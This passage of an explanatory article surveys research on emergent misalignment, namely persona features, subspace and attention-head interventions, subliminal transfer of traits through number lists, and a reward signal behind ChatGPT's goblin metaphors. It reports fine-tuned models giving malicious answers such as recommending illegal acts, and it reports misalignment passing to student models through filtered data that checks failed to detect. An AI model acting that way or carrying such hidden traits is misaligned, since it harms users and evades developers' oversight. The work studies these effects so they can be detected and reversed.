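The toxic persona feature is only part of the mechanism. Steering with it made the model recommend illegal acts more often but did not increase factual errors, whereas steering with one of the sarcasm features did produce factual errors. No single feature reproduced the mix of bad behaviour seen in any of the fine-tuned models. Wang and colleagues suggest that explaining how the features interact may require studying circuits.

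The researchers also trained OpenAI's o3-mini, a model that writes out its reasoning, with reinforcement learning that rewarded wrong answers. It too became misaligned, and its reasoning sometimes referred to a "bad boy persona" or other characters besides ChatGPT. A reward carries much less information than a written example to imitate, so this result suggests that the model could already represent something close to the malicious behaviour.

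### Reversing the effect

OpenAI reports that 30 further training steps on 120 examples of secure code brought misalignment in the model trained on insecure code back to 0 per cent. Retraining on correct health advice, which had nothing to do with code, reduced it to 0.5 per cent. But the model retrained on health advice was still more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code, so the health advice had mostly suppressed the broad misalignment without undoing what the model learned from the insecure code.

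The toxic persona feature may also give early warning of misalignment. When Wang and colleagues mixed good and bad training examples, the feature became noticeably more active with 5 per cent bad examples, although none of the model's answers to the test questions were misaligned at that level. Mild misalignment appeared with 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

They acknowledge that theirs was an easy case. They knew which behaviour to look for, a second model could detect it reliably, and the fine-tuning was short enough that an autoencoder trained on the original model still worked. The search might fail if the misbehaviour were rare or unknown.

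### Persona features in open models

Outside researchers can't inspect GPT-4o's activations, so *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in four openly available models. It compared each model trained on harmful medical, legal or security advice with a copy trained on good advice about the same subject. This excludes features that become more active just because the model was trained on text about medicine, for example. Between 17 and 35 per cent of answers from the models trained on harmful advice were misaligned, compared with less than half a per cent from the copies.

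Features related to jailbreaks, sarcasm, manipulation and role-play had become more active, while features related to refusals and the assistant's identity had become less active. The researchers chose about 30 candidates per model and steered with each. Only a fifth of them caused misalignment, but some had very large effects. In the largest model, Gemma 3 27B, one feature raised the misalignment rate to 62 per cent, compared with 35 per cent from fine-tuning. Subtracting one feature from misaligned versions of Gemma 2 9B lowered their rate to about 1 per cent.

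The researchers also steered three of the models with 50 random features each, drawn from the same lists of most-shifted features. At the best steering strength that kept answers coherent, the random features caused misalignment in 0.06 to 0.20 per cent of answers on average, compared with 2.2 to 4.6 per cent for the selected features. Steering in general therefore does not explain the effects.

The size of a feature's shift during fine-tuning did not predict how strongly it steered the model. The features that were best at causing misalignment were also not always the best at suppressing it. A direction that can produce malicious answers when researchers add it is therefore not necessarily the one the fine-tuned model uses.

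### A structure that exists before fine-tuning

If fine-tuning amplifies a persona, the model should contain that persona beforehand. Nadaf tested this in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. The model wrote a response, then processed it twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the same speaker as careful. Since the words were the same, the difference in activations should reflect the speaker's persona rather than the content of the response.

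Repeating this for many responses in four subject areas gave four directions per area, which span a four-dimensional subspace of the model's 5,120-dimensional residual stream. On a scale where identical subspaces score 1, subspaces from different areas overlapped by 0.513 on average. Random subspaces of this size would overlap by 4/5,120, or about 0.0008. The model therefore represented reckless speakers similarly whether they were discussing code or sport.

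Nadaf then fine-tuned the model on bad advice while removing the shared subspace from its activations at every step. This kind of removal, called a projection, deletes the part of a vector that lies along the removed direction, which can also disturb features that overlap with that direction. In the earlier colour example, projecting out the red direction (1, 0) turns the green vector (−1/2, √3/2) into (0, √3/2).

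| Removed during fine-tuning | Misaligned answers | Without the removal |
|---|---|---|
| Persona subspace, from the activations | 0.0% | 27.7% |
| Random subspace of the same size, from the activations | 27.5% | 27.7% |
| Persona subspace, from the weight gradient | 26.6% | 26.7% |

The last row shows the gradient experiment, which left the activations alone and instead blocked changes to how the weights write into the residual stream along the subspace. The model still became misaligned, possibly because a network can change an activation by changing the inputs to the weights that write it, without changing those weights. The comparison with the activation experiment is not exact, because the gradient experiment trained fewer of the model's weight matrices.

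The converse experiment added the subspace to the original model without fine-tuning it. As the amount added increased, the rate of misaligned answers rose from 0 to 0.3, 5.6, 19.8 and 45.4 per cent. Adding a random vector of the same length had no effect.

Nadaf concludes that the subspace is necessary and sufficient for broad misalignment, but the evidence for necessity has a serious weakness because removing the subspace also eliminated the narrow behaviour. A score for how well the model had learned to give bad advice in its training area fell from 0.902 to 0.000. The removal may have left the model unable to represent any bad character, in which case it prevented broad misalignment by stopping the model from learning the bad behaviour at all.

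The timing of the intervention also matters, since removing the subspace from a model that was already misaligned eliminated only 36 per cent of its misalignment. Either the fine-tuned model also produces misalignment in other ways, or the later intervention is weaker. Editing the finished weights also failed. After one such edit, adding the same small amount of the persona direction brought the behaviour back, and about 97 per cent of the direction had re-formed inside the subspace that the edit was meant to clear.

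### Shared attention heads

Models that turn malicious after training on different data might use the same components. In *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?*, Haseeb and Tahir (2026) examined three copies of a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, one trained on harmful medical advice, one on risky financial advice and one on dangerous sports advice. For each copy, they calculated a misalignment direction from the difference in activations between misaligned and aligned answers. They then patched the output of one attention head at a time from the fine-tuned copy into the original model to see which heads moved its activations along that direction.

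They did this for 368 heads in each copy and kept the top five. Three heads appeared in all three lists. Three random lists would have an average of 5³/368², or about 0.001, heads in common.

To test whether the heads affect behaviour, they replaced the outputs of each copy's top five heads with those of the same heads in the original model while the copy wrote its answers. For comparison, they did the same with five other heads chosen at random from the same layers.

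| Training data | Misaligned answers | Top five heads replaced | Random heads replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical advice | 38.9% | 22.9% | 33.5% |
| Financial advice | 50.7% | 12.5% | 55.3% |
| Sports advice | 41.7% | 11.1% | 42.6% |

The five heads clearly contribute, especially in the copies trained on financial and sports advice, but they are not the whole circuit, since between 11 and 23 per cent of the answers were still misaligned. The test used only nine questions, with 16 answers to each.

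The shared heads were partly interchangeable. When the researchers transplanted the three heads' outputs from one copy into another, they recovered 59 to 119 per cent of the effect that the second copy's own heads had on its preference for misaligned answers. All three copies started from the same model and learned from similar kinds of advice, so the result does not show that a model trained on insecure code would use these heads.

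### Tracing the persona to pre-training text

The persona features most likely come from pre-training, in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. To predict novels and forum arguments, a model needs some way to predict what villains and cynics will write next. Vetter and colleagues searched for such text by running a million web documents through their models and ranking the documents by how strongly each activated the features that caused misalignment. The top documents repeatedly involved villainous characters, domination and harmful uses of power. The researchers used an open collection of documents as a stand-in for the models' real pre-training data, which are secret.

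Models fine-tuned on these documents did not reliably become misaligned. Training on the same content did change the models' behaviour after a language model had rewritten it as questions and answers. Villainous content is therefore not enough on its own, and either the question-and-answer form or the phrasing of machine-written text also seems to matter.

A different experiment supports the explanation based on the form of the training data. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) trained models on answers that people had written to chemistry questions on a public forum. Both the best-rated and the worst-rated answers caused broad misalignment, and the worst-rated caused more. Machine phrasing can't explain this, because people wrote the answers. Malice can't explain it either, at least for the best-rated answers. Some of the effect may come from the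 models losing part of their earlier safety training, which is known to happen even with harmless data.

Wang and colleagues also trained GPT-4o on data written by people. The model gave misaligned answers only when it was also becoming incoherent, and they suspect this is a different effect from emergent misalignment. Researchers who study emergent misalignment in models trained on human-written data therefore need to distinguish it from more general damage to the model.

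### How fragile the effect is

Some researchers think the evidence for emergent misalignment depends too much on superficial properties of the training data. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct on risky financial advice, then safe advice, then risky advice again. At first, their results looked like a stronger version of OpenAI's. Just 40 safe examples sharply reduced the misalignment, and the second round of risky advice hardly brought it back.

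They then noticed that the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones. After they matched the lengths, the second round of risky advice did make the model misaligned again. They concluded that response length largely explained why the recovery had seemed fast and permanent.

This casts some doubt on OpenAI's quick reversals, especially the one that used health advice. Health advice looks nothing like code, so the change of format may have contributed to its effect. Secure and insecure code are much more alike, and both sets contained answers to the same requests, so a difference in form is a less likely explanation for the reversal with secure code.

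Rao and colleagues also looked for a sudden turn in the direction of the weight changes, which an earlier study had linked to the start of misalignment. They found one at step 200, but the model's answers did not change at that point, and the turn did not recur in later rounds. This is evidence against using such a turn as a sign that misalignment is starting, but it does not bear on the persona features, which they did not measure. They also reproduced the misalignment and state that their results do not imply it is absent.

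### Whether the models adopt a persona

Li and colleagues argue that emergent misalignment is ordinary generalisation and that talk of an evil persona makes it seem more mysterious than it is. They expect a model that learns a behaviour on some prompts to show more of it on similar prompts. They measured similarity before any fine-tuning by comparing the original model's activations for 822 test prompts with its average activations for the training prompts. After fine-tuning, the models gave more harmful answers to the prompts closer to the training data. The average correlation between distance and harm was −0.73 across 12 combinations of model and dataset.

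This strong relationship probably overstates how predictable a single answer is, because the researchers averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and used the layer that gave the best correlation. For the advice datasets, the closer prompts also tended to be more open-ended, which leaves more room for a harmful answer. Zhang and colleagues found a weaker version of the pattern, in which activations recorded before fine-tuning predicted 20 to 50 per cent of the variation in later alignment scores.

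The form of the training data also mattered. Li and colleagues rewrote bad medical advice as short computer functions that returned the same advice, and made similar changes to other datasets. Models trained on the code versions were misaligned about half as often. This fits Betley and colleagues' observation that their insecure-code models gave more misaligned answers when asked to answer in the format of Python code.

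Li and colleagues also tested whether all misaligned models share one direction. The directions from models trained on medical and financial advice had a similarity of 0.77, where 1 means identical and 0 means unrelated. The similarity between the medical-advice and insecure-code directions was −0.04. Removing a medical model's own direction cut its misalignment from 4.5 to 1.3 per cent, but removing the insecure-code direction from the same model raised it to 15.3 per cent. Removing the same direction from every misaligned model could therefore make some of them worse.

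This is consistent with the shared attention heads, which were found in three models trained on advice. It is harder to reconcile with Nadaf's subspace, in which code overlapped with the other areas. But Nadaf measured how a model that had not been fine-tuned represents reckless speakers, while Li and colleagues measured what fine-tuning changed. Different datasets may use the same existing structure in different ways.

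Their case against a general evil persona is weaker. They compared fine-tuned models with models that had only been told to be evil. Harm fell with distance in the fine-tuned models but showed almost no relationship with distance in the others, where the correlation averaged −0.08. However, the correlations for the four models tested ranged from −0.66 to +0.69. The −0.66 came from Olmo, where telling the model to be evil produced the same pattern as fine-tuning, which gave −0.65.

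The distance results rule out a complete switch, in which the model becomes equally evil on every subject. A fine-tuned GPT-4o also gave acceptable answers 80 per cent of the time, so it had not switched completely. The distance results are compatible with a persona feature that fine-tuning activates more strongly on some prompts than on others.

### Why training would choose the broad change

Tests with matched random controls in several models provide good evidence that certain directions control the malicious behaviour. But knowing what controls a behaviour does not explain how it arose, just as deleting h2 repaired the alarm without revealing the missing training example.

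Wang and colleagues propose that training on the 6,000 examples of insecure code made the model more like a malicious character. Such a character is more likely than a helpful assistant to hand over insecure code, so becoming more like it lowers the loss on those examples. The character would also do harm on other subjects, and nothing in the examples discourages this.

A simplified model shows how training could favour the character over a narrower change. Suppose the model's tendency to write insecure code is

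s = a·p + b·c

where p is the activity of a malicious persona feature and c is the activity of a feature that concerns only insecure code. Both start at zero. The gradient raises p in proportion to a and c in proportion to b, so their contributions to s grow in proportion to a² and b². If a = 2 and b = 1, the persona supplies 4/5 of the change, even though the narrow feature could have done the whole job. When the user is a teacher who asks for insecure code, a helpful assistant would write it too. In that case a is close to zero, and training leaves the persona alone.

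This account fits the security-class control, but the evidence for it is mixed. Zhang and colleagues tried several learning schedules on risky financial advice and never found a model that had learned the advice equally well and was clearly less misaligned. They also cite a 2026 study by Soligo and colleagues in which training reached the general solution more easily than the narrow one. Both results suggest that training more readily produces the broad change, but neither shows that a persona is the reason.

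Nadaf measured the preference more directly by calculating how the first training step would change the model's leaning towards misaligned answers. A step on insecure code would increase it slightly more than a step on the same code requested for teaching. But a step on ordinary harmless conversation would increase it even more, so the measure does not single out malicious data. After full training, the teaching versions of this model gave misaligned answers 4.5 to 8.0 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 to 5.2 per cent for the insecure-code versions. The teaching control had made intent look decisive in GPT-4o, but it did not do so in this smaller model, where the effect was weak.

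It is also uncertain when a model acquires the persona. Nadaf extracted the subspace from a model that had already had assistant training, and that training could have created or reshaped the subspace. In the original experiments a base model became misaligned, which suggests that pre-training is enough to produce the persona, but nobody has shown that this model contains the same subspace.

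## Student models that acquired traits from unrelated numbers

A model can also become malicious after training on data that contain nothing malicious. In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned language models on lists of numbers that other models had written. The fine-tuned models acquired some of the other models' traits, including a preference for owls and a tendency to give harmful answers. *Nature* published the work in April 2026 as *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*.

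Researchers can now locate much of the signal, both in the numbers and in the activations of the student models. They disagree about how the numbers produce the trait and which kinds of training allow it.

### Owls in lists of numbers

The experiments use distillation, in which developers train one model, the student, to imitate the outputs of another, the teacher. Companies do this to make cheaper versions of large models, and they often filter the teacher's outputs first to remove anything the student should not learn.

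Cloud and colleagues told a teacher model that it loved owls, then asked it to continue short lists of numbers. They discarded every answer that contained anything except numbers in a strict format, and used the rest to fine-tune a student, a fresh copy of the same model that never received the instruction about owls. According to Nature Asia's *LLM traits can leak into other models through hidden signals in data* (2026), students based on OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named the teacher's favourite animal or tree more than 60 per cent of the time. Students whose teacher had no favourite named that animal or tree 12 per cent of the time.

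Misalignment passed to students in the same way. A student trained on numbers from a misaligned teacher gave harmful answers, even though the researchers had removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666. In a more realistic version, the teacher had developed emergent misalignment after training on insecure code, and the student was trained on the teacher's written reasoning about mathematics problems. The researchers kept only reasoning that reached the right answer and showed no sign of misalignment. The student still became misaligned, while students of aligned teachers did not.

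Cloud and colleagues tried three ways to find the traits in the data, and none worked reliably. They read many examples, asked language models to classify the data, and placed examples in a model's prompt to see whether it would pick up the trait without training.

An invented example shows how such checks could miss a trait. Suppose the instruction about owls raises the share of the number 087 from 1 in 100 to 2 in 100. In 30,000 numbers, 087 then appears about 600 times instead of 300. Chance would almost never produce so large a difference, but no single list would look odd, and a reader would have to know which number to count to notice the difference.

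The signal also seems to be specific to the model that produced it. Numbers from GPT-4.1 nano, a small OpenAI model, passed traits to a student based on GPT-4.1 nano but not to one based on Qwen2.5. If the numbers were generally associated with owls, both students should have learned the association. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o did pass traits to each other, which Cloud and colleagues think is probably because both were developed from the same partly trained model.

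The owl teacher's numbers affect the student because the two models began as the same network. Nobody trained the teacher to send a signal, whereas in CycleGAN, training adjusted both image translators until one could use the other's invisible marks.

### A digit classifier that learned from noise

Subliminal learning also occurs in networks small enough to analyse. Cloud and colleagues demonstrated it in a handwritten-digit classifier, and Kitkana and Arora (2026) repeated the experiment 100 times in *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*.

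Their network has two hidden layers of 256 units and 13 outputs. Ten outputs stand for the digits, and the other three stand for nothing. The teacher and the student start with identical random weights. The experiment then has two stages:

1. The teacher trains on 50,000 images of digits, with a loss that covers only the ten digit outputs. The three extra outputs change too, because they depend on the same hidden layers.
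2. The student trains to match the teacher's three extra outputs on 60,000 images of random noise. It receives no digits, no labels and none of the teacher's digit outputs.

When Kitkana and Arora then gave the student real digits, it classified 55 per cent of them correctly on average, compared with 10 per cent for guessing. Individual runs ranged from 26 to 76 per cent.

*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (2026), an analysis of this case, notes that the digit outputs and the extra outputs interact only through the shared hidden layers. The student's improvement must therefore come from its hidden layers. The weights from the last hidden layer to the digit outputs had no effect on the student's loss, so they kept their random starting values.

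An older experiment by Hinton and colleagues had produced a similar result. Their student model learned to recognise 3s from a teacher's outputs for other digits, but it received images of real digits and the teacher's outputs for every class, including 3.

### Why one step moves the student towards the teacher

Cloud and colleagues prove that if a student and teacher start from the same weights, a single, sufficiently small step of gradient descent on the teacher's outputs moves the student towards the teacher, whatever the inputs are. A version of the result for squared loss has a proof of only a few lines.

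Let θ₀ be the list of shared starting weights and Δ_T the small change that training made to the teacher's weights. Let f(θ) be the list of all the outputs that the student has to imitate, for all the inputs. J is a table of slopes, which records how fast each of these outputs changes with each weight at θ₀. The student's loss is

L(θ) = ½‖f(θ) − f(θ₀ + Δ_T)‖²

For a small change, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about JΔ_T. The gradient of the loss at the student's starting point is therefore

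∇L(θ₀) = Jᵀ(f(θ₀) − f(θ₀ + Δ_T)) ≈ −JᵀJΔ_T

where Jᵀ is J with its rows and columns exchanged. The student takes a step of size η against the gradient:

Δ_S ≈ η·JᵀJΔ_T

To compare the directions of the two changes, multiply them entry by entry and add the results. This inner product is

Δ_T · Δ_S ≈ η·‖JΔ_T‖² ≥ 0

A sum of squares cannot be negative, so the student's step never points away from the teacher's change. To this approximation, the inner product is zero only if the teacher's change leaves all the imitated outputs unchanged. The argument does not depend on what the inputs show, so it holds for noise as well as for digits. If Δ_T came from one step of gradient descent on the digit loss, the student's step also lowers that loss or leaves it unchanged.

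A network with one hidden unit shows why the shared start matters. Let the hidden unit be h = w·x. The class output is h, an extra output is 0.5·h, and training changes only w. The teacher and student both start at w = 1. Training raises the teacher's w to 1.2, so its extra output for x = 1 rises from 0.5 to 0.6. Training the student to match only that extra output raises its w to 1.2 as well, so its class output also matches the teacher's.

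Suppose the student had started with a weight of −0.5 on the extra output. It could then match the teacher's extra output of 0.6 only with w = −1.2, which would give its class output the wrong sign.

### What the theorem leaves open

The guarantee covers one small step, but the digit student took about 300 steps. Kitkana and Arora therefore compared two gradients throughout its training, one for imitating the extra outputs and one for classifying digits. The gradients had a positive inner product at 78 per cent of steps, but the average similarity between their directions was only 0.0075.

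This weak overlap still caused the student to learn the digits. When Kitkana and Arora removed the shared part from each of the student's steps, accuracy on digits fell to 10.1 per cent, but the student learned to match the extra outputs as well as before.

The theorem explains much less about language models. A teacher that was only instructed to love owls has the same weights as the student before training, so its Δ_T is zero and the theorem does not explain why the instruction's effect should pass to the student. The theorem applies more directly to teachers that acquired their trait by fine-tuning, which Cloud and colleagues also tested. But the language-model students learned from numbers sampled from the teacher's probabilities rather than from the probabilities themselves. Even where the theorem applies, we cannot tell from an inner product slightly above zero which of the teacher's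 traits the student will acquire or how strongly.

### Numbers linked to animals

Zur, Loftus and colleagues (2025), in *It's Owl in the Numbers*, looked for the signal in particular numbers. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, but it computes their probabilities from a vector with only a few thousand entries. Some tokens must therefore share directions, as features do in superposition, so raising the probability of one also raises the probability of others. Zur and colleagues call such tokens entangled, and they propose that an instruction to love owls makes the teacher write certain numbers more often, and that a student trained on those numbers becomes more likely to say "owl".

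Researchers tested the link between numbers and animals without fine-tuning. When they told Qwen2.5-7B that it loved the number 23 and asked for its favourite animal, the probability of "cat" rose from 1 to 90 per cent. Similar instructions worked for 12 of 18 animals, compared with 7 of 18 for subliminal learning, and the two sets of animals overlapped. For most animals, the entangled numbers were also unusually common in the data from the teacher model with that preference.

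However, entangled tokens explain only part of the effect. In GPT-4.1 nano, Zur and colleagues stopped the teacher from writing any number with a probability below 5 per cent, which should exclude most entangled numbers. The success rate for owls fell from 60 to about 28 per cent.

*Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning* (Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues, 2026) traces the effect to divergence tokens, the rare places in a list where teachers with different favourites would write different numbers. A teacher that favours owls and one that favours cats might write nearly all the same numbers but differ on the fourth. When Schrodi and colleagues left these places out of the student's loss, most of the transfer disappeared. They also found that the effect does not need entangled tokens.

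*Subliminal Learning as Trait-Direction Drift* (2026) measured how concentrated the signal is. It compared each token's probability under an owl instruction with its probability under neutral instructions. On average, the five tokens with the largest differences accounted for 67 per cent of a list's total difference.

The signal may take different forms in different models. Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026), in *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, replaced every number in a teacher's lists with a random draw that preserved only how often the teacher used each number. This kept 40 to 92 per cent of the transfer in Pythia-160M, a small open model, and 5 to 36 per cent in OLMo-1B, another open model. Number frequencies therefore carry much of the signal in Pythia-160M, while the signal in OLMo-1B depends more on the order of the numbers.

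Both token accounts describe where the signal lies in the data, but they do not explain why a student that learns to write 087 slightly more often would also change its answers about animals in general. Entanglement predicts, for example, that the student should output "cat" more often whatever the question, but a student with a preference for cats does not answer "cat" when asked for its least favourite animal.

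### A single direction in the activations

Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, propose an internal mechanism. They argue that an instruction such as "You love cats" acts much like a steering vector, and that the student learns this vector from the numbers. They calculated two vectors:

- v_teacher is the average change in the original model's activations when the instruction replaces a neutral one.
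- v_student is the average change that fine-tuning makes to the student's activations, with a neutral instruction both times.

To illustrate the proposal with invented figures, suppose that adding v_teacher to a model's activations raises its score for "cat" by 2 and its score for 087 by 0.1. The filter removes every mention of cats but leaves the extra 087s. The student can lower its loss by learning to add the same vector, which also raises its score for "cat". Adding a fixed vector has the same effect as changing a layer's biases, so this account also treats the instructed teacher as a model with slightly different weights, which brings the case closer to the conditions of the theorem.

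During fine-tuning, the student's activations shifted steadily towards v_teacher, while those of students trained on neutral numbers had a similarity to it of only about 0.1. Intervening on the vectors gave stronger evidence. When Blank and colleagues removed v_teacher from the teacher's activations while it wrote the numbers, the student acquired almost none of the trait. When they added v_teacher to a model without the instruction, the numbers it produced passed on the trait. After fine-tuning, resetting a student's activations along v_student to their original values removed more than half of the behaviour.

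The account also predicts which traits will transfer. Blank and colleagues steered the original model with the vectors for 16 animals, and students generally learned to prefer the animals for which steering had the strongest effect, with a correlation of 0.75. Steering had no effect for four animals, and students did not acquire a preference for any of them. Different models represent the same animal with different vectors, which would explain why traits rarely pass between them. A vector from OLMo made OLMo worse at predicting the numbers that Qwen had written under the same instruction.

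Other experiments support parts of this account. In *Subliminal Steering*, Morgulis and Hewitt (2026) used a steering vector to bias the teacher and found that the student acquired the vector itself, in the same layers. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) trained models that process images as well as text. After training on numbers alone, 53 of 56 students represented unrelated images as closer to the teacher's trait. The shift was about as large when the teacher hated owls as when it loved them, so students seem to acquire the concept partly independently of the teacher's attitude towards it.

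Zhao and Zhong (2026), in *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning*, compared the token and activation accounts. They gave teachers 30 different favourite colours, cities, animals or trees and measured how each student's preferences changed for all 30. Students often moved towards something related to the teacher's trait. A teacher that preferred emerald could raise its student's preference for "green" more than for "emerald". Steering with the teacher's vector predicted the pattern of changes with correlations of 0.35 to 0.81 across 12 set-ups. The similarity between the numbers that two traits favour predicted these changes slightly less well in every set-up, with correlations of 0.28 to 0.72. Entangled tokens predicted little, with correlations between −0.13 and 0.44.

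Blank and colleagues acknowledge that a single vector is unlikely to be the whole mechanism. Adding v_student to the original Qwen model did not reproduce the full preference for cats, and removing it from the student did not eliminate the preference. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) challenges the single-vector explanation more strongly, reporting that students imitate a steering vector when the teacher had one, but not when the teacher had only an instruction. Its experiments used Gemma and Llama models, while the clearest results for the single vector come from Qwen, so the disagreement may partly reflect the choice of models.

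More complicated behaviour may need more than one vector. In *Beyond Owls* (Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues, 2026), students learned skills such as counting letters more accurately and predicting the outputs of a randomly generated network. On both tasks, they outperformed models steered with a vector when the test questions differed from the training data. The effect depended heavily on details of the set-up.

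### Low-rank fine-tuning

Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute the effect to the method of fine-tuning. Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in a model. Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, is a cheaper method that leaves the original weights fixed and learns a small addition to them:

W = W₀ + (α/r)·BA

Here W₀ is the original table of weights, with d rows and k columns. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and k columns. The number r is the rank, and α sets the size of the addition. For a table of 4,096 by 4,096, full fine-tuning adjusts 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 8 adjusts 65,536. At rank 1, the addition can move a layer's output along only one direction, so it resembles a steering vector.

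Nief and colleagues varied the rank and the system prompt, a standing instruction that comes before the user's message. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 lists from a teacher model that favoured wolves, using Qwen's usual system prompt, which gives the model's name and maker. Before fine-tuning, 8.9 per cent of the model's answers mentioned wolves. The table shows the rates after fine-tuning.

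| System prompt in the test | Rank 2 | Rank 8 | Rank 32 | Rank 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same as in training | 1.0% | 20.8% | 50.4% | 22.0% |
| Empty | 11.4% | 12.9% | 12.9% | 10.7% |
| ChatGPT's name and maker | 16.8% | 18.8% | 19.9% | 15.5% |

The preference was strongest at rank 32 with the training prompt and weaker at higher and lower ranks. It nearly vanished with an empty prompt. The prompt therefore acts as part of the trigger, and Nief and colleagues traced this largely to a single word. For students that preferred cats or eagles, applying the learned addition only at the word "Qwen" restored most of the effect, and leaving it out only at that word removed most of the effect.

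A student can have a trait that a test with a different system prompt would miss. Nief and colleagues conclude that subliminal learning is fragile, and Schrodi and colleagues also found that rewording the prompts usually suppressed it.

The low-rank and steering-vector accounts overlap. Nief and colleagues found that the strongest single direction in the learned addition reproduced most of the effect at ranks below 64, which fits the idea of a single vector. Neither team found any effect in language models under full fine-tuning. Blank and colleagues, who tested this in Qwen, Llama and OLMo, suggest that full fine-tuning also teaches the student the vector, but too weakly to change its behaviour. Nief and colleagues conclude from the result that low-rank training causes the effect.

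### More data and full fine-tuning

Later experiments also found the effect under full fine-tuning. *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026) reproduced the peak at middle ranks and showed that it came from using the same learning rate, or step size, at every rank, even though low ranks need larger steps. With the best learning rate for each rank, the lowest ranks transferred the trait most strongly.

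The amount of data mattered even more. With 25,800 lists from a teacher model that preferred cats, a student with a rank-1 addition named the cat as its favourite animal 87 per cent of the time, compared with 3 per cent for a fully fine-tuned student. With 500,000 lists, the preference transferred strongly at every rank tested and with full fine-tuning.

Feng and colleagues found that students with high ranks acquired less of the preference from 10,000 lists, even when these were repeated up to 40 times, than from two passes through 25,800 different lists. The researchers suggest that a student with many adjustable weights can memorise a small set of lists, but that as the set grows, memorising becomes harder and a general shift towards cats becomes the simplest way to predict the numbers.

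If this is right, limiting a high-rank student in another way should also strengthen the effect. With 10,000 lists, students at rank 256 barely acquired the preference. When Feng and colleagues added a penalty on large weights, these students acquired it about as strongly as students at rank 8, or more strongly. This is surprising because developers normally use such penalties to stop training from changing a model too much.

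Feng and colleagues chose the learning rate that gave the most transfer while keeping the student coherent, so their figures show how strong the effect can be rather than its strength in a typical training run. Their main tests of subliminal learning also covered only one model and a few animals. Low-rank training makes the effect much easier to produce, but it is not necessary, since Tang and colleagues independently found transfer in Pythia-160M under full fine-tuning.

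Blank and colleagues had also concluded that the effect requires an adaptive optimiser, a version of gradient descent that adjusts the step size separately for each weight. But Feng's and Tang's teams both produced the effect with plain gradient descent when they used larger steps. Feng's experiments also needed enough different lists.

Feng and colleagues always tested their students with the same default system prompt as in training, so their results do not show whether a trait learned from 500,000 lists would also appear under other system prompts.

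### Other starting weights and closed models

The shared start is also a less strict requirement than it first seemed. Tang and colleagues trained many teacher and student pairs and counted the students whose preference for the teacher's animal exceeded that of every comparison student. When teacher and student came from the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students passed this test, with a median gain of 35 percentage points. When the two models had different starting weights and were pre-trained on data in a different order, 19 per cent passed, with a median gain of 0.8 percentage points.

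Such small gains are consistent with Cloud and colleagues not finding reliable transfer between unrelated models. They also show that the numbers can affect a network that started from different parameters, a case the one-step theorem does not cover. Models trained on similar text may develop partly similar links between numbers and animals.

Traits pass between different models more easily through ordinary text than through numbers. Feng and colleagues describe a related method, phantom transfer, in which a teacher model with a hidden preference answers everyday questions. Later investigators found faint traces of the preference in the answers that some readers and language models could detect. Phantom transfer is therefore less puzzling than the owl numbers, in which nobody found readable traces.

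The results from OpenAI's models are the least explained. Cloud and colleagues found a strong and consistent effect in these models, while the effect in open models was patchy. OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works, so outside researchers cannot tell whether the owl students received low-rank updates. They also cannot read GPT-4.1's activations to look for a steering vector, or vary the rank to see whether the preference for owls disappears.

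## ChatGPT's goblins and the reward that produced them

In April 2026, OpenAI published an account of how it used its own training records to find out why ChatGPT had started putting goblins, gremlins and other creatures into its metaphors. ChatGPT told one user that "ovens are filthy little goblins", an example from Mother Jones' *Sam Altman's ChatGPT Couldn't Stop Obsessing Over Goblins* (2026). OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) attributes the habit to a reward signal meant to encourage a playful style in one of ChatGPT's optional personalities. OpenAI searched the model's outputs, rewards and training data, but its account does not describe what happened in the model's hidden layers.

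### Tracing the word through the records

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that ChatGPT had become oddly overfamiliar, and the company checked it for verbal tics. A safety researcher who had seen "goblin" and "gremlin" in a few responses asked for those words to be included. Use of "goblin" had risen by 175 per cent since the launch and "gremlin" by 52 per cent. OpenAI did not find this especially alarming at the time. It has not published how common the words were before the launch, so the rise in "goblin" could be, for example, from 4 mentions in 10,000 responses to 11.

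Mentions of the creatures increased again with GPT-5.4, and this time OpenAI sorted ChatGPT's responses by personality. Users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, whose system prompt included the instruction to "undercut pretension through playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5 per cent of responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, so Nerdy responses mentioned goblins, on average, about 78 times as often as other responses.

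OpenAI argues that an internet trend would have spread more evenly. The uneven spread is weak evidence on its own, because asking any model for playful language would bring out playful words, wherever the model had learned them.

The investigators used Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, to examine answers the model had written during reinforcement learning. They compared answers containing "goblin" or "gremlin" with answers to the same task that contained neither. Comparing within a task matters because a request for a fantasy story can produce goblins regardless of the reward. The reward signal designed to encourage the Nerdy style stood out because it tended to score answers containing either word higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets.

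If mentioning creatures had no effect on the reward, answers that mentioned them would score higher in about half of the datasets. OpenAI does not report how many datasets there were or how large the difference in scores was. The figure would fit 16 datasets out of 21, and chance alone would produce a result at least that high about once in 75 tries. It would also fit 160 out of 210, which would be very unlikely by chance.

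Even a slight preference can have a large effect because training applies it repeatedly. If each of 50 updates raised the odds of a goblin by 5 per cent, the odds would end up about 11 times as high.

### From one personality to the others

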